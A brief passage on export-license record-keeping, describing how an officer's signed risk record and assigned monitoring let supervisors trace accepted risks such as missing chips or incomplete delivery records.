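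The officer should sign the record before issuing the license and assign someone to watch for each event on the last list. If an inspector later finds 40 chips missing, a supervisor can see from the record that the officer knew about this risk and accepted it. If the delivery records turn out to be incomplete, the supervisor will know which other licenses depended on the same assumption.
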